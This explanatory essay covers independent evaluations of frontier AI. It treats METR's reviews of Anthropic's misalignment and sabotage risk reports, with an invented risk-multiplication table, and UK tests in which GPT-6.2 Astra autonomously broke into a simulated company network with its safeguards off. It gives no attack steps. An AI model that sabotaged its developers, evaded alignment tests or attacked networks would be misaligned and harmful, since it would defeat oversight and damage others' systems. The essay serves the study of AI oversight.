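METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

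The reasons matter because they affect how long the verdict will last. Suppose two reviewers estimate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities. The numbers are invented:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | 1% | 10% |
| A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | 50% | 2% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 20% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |

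Both reviewers put the risk at 0.1%. Suppose the developer then trains a more capable model, and both reviewers put the second probability at 50%. Reviewer A's risk estimate stays at 0.1%, but Reviewer B's rises to 2.5%. Reviewer B, like METR, thinks the earlier model was safe mostly because it wasn't capable enough, so the earlier verdict gives little reason to release its successor.

METR's agreement was also not an independent confirmation, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". If Anthropic had overlooked something, the reviewers would probably have missed it too. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

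METR had raised similar objections before. Anthropic's February report argued that the risk from models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. The main disagreement was over how likely the alignment tests were to expose a misaligned model.

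*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November, after METR had seen extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so better access to the same evidence didn't settle that question.

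Readers can't resolve conflicting findings either when key evidence is withheld. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

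Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't just endorse Anthropic's claims. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR gets its powers from an agreement with the company it reviews, not from the law as a bank supervisor does.

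### The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, when it launched the model in November 2026. On December 1 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results that supported the rating. It had tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and secure. The institute had deliberately left a weakness for models to find in earlier simulations, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it planted none in this one.

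GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Twelve successes out of 12 give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run shared this network's peculiarities. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, both of which made the task easier.

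Another evaluator got a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates on FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both evaluators found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. But a "Critical" rating might seem doubtful to someone who saw only the Elite results and obvious to someone who saw only the Zero Energy results. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for these models, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

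OpenAI's framework helps resolve this conflict. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world systems. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. FrontierCyber is closer to the first condition and Zero Energy to the second. Because either is enough, failing the Elite challenges doesn't cancel success on Zero Energy. Someone still has to judge whether an undefended simulation counts as a hardened target.

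The institute's support for the rating may not be fully independent of OpenAI's decision. The institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the launch. If OpenAI already knew the results when it chose the rating, the two verdicts partly rest on the same evidence.

Agreement on the rating also doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have released the model. The AI Security Institute tested it with its cyber safeguards switched off, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. The test is good evidence that the model needs strong safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model has them.

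### Fixed rules or judgment?

The main argument for fixing rules in advance is that people who have seen the results can usually find a reason to prefer the result that suits them. Gringras's reanalyses showed how easy this is, since reasonable choices made the same agent set-up look either harmful or helpful.

Fixed rules work less well when the tests quickly go out of date. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and the tasks couldn't establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends and information from Anthropic. A rule based only on the 38 tasks would have excluded that other evidence.

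One weakness of judgment is that it can depend heavily on the developer. For the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Because there are no agreed weights for the 212 scores, two careful reviewers could easily reach different conclusions.

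One compromise is to use judgment to weigh the evidence but decide in advance what to do if the conflict remains unresolved. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, and developers don't have to decide which test was right before acting.

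Such a default is much harder to keep when it requires stopping work instead of adding protections. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the third version of Anthropic's policy for abandoning the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both have a point, because as evaluations become less able to rule out danger, a commitment to stop would apply more often and cost the company more, but it would also do the most good then.
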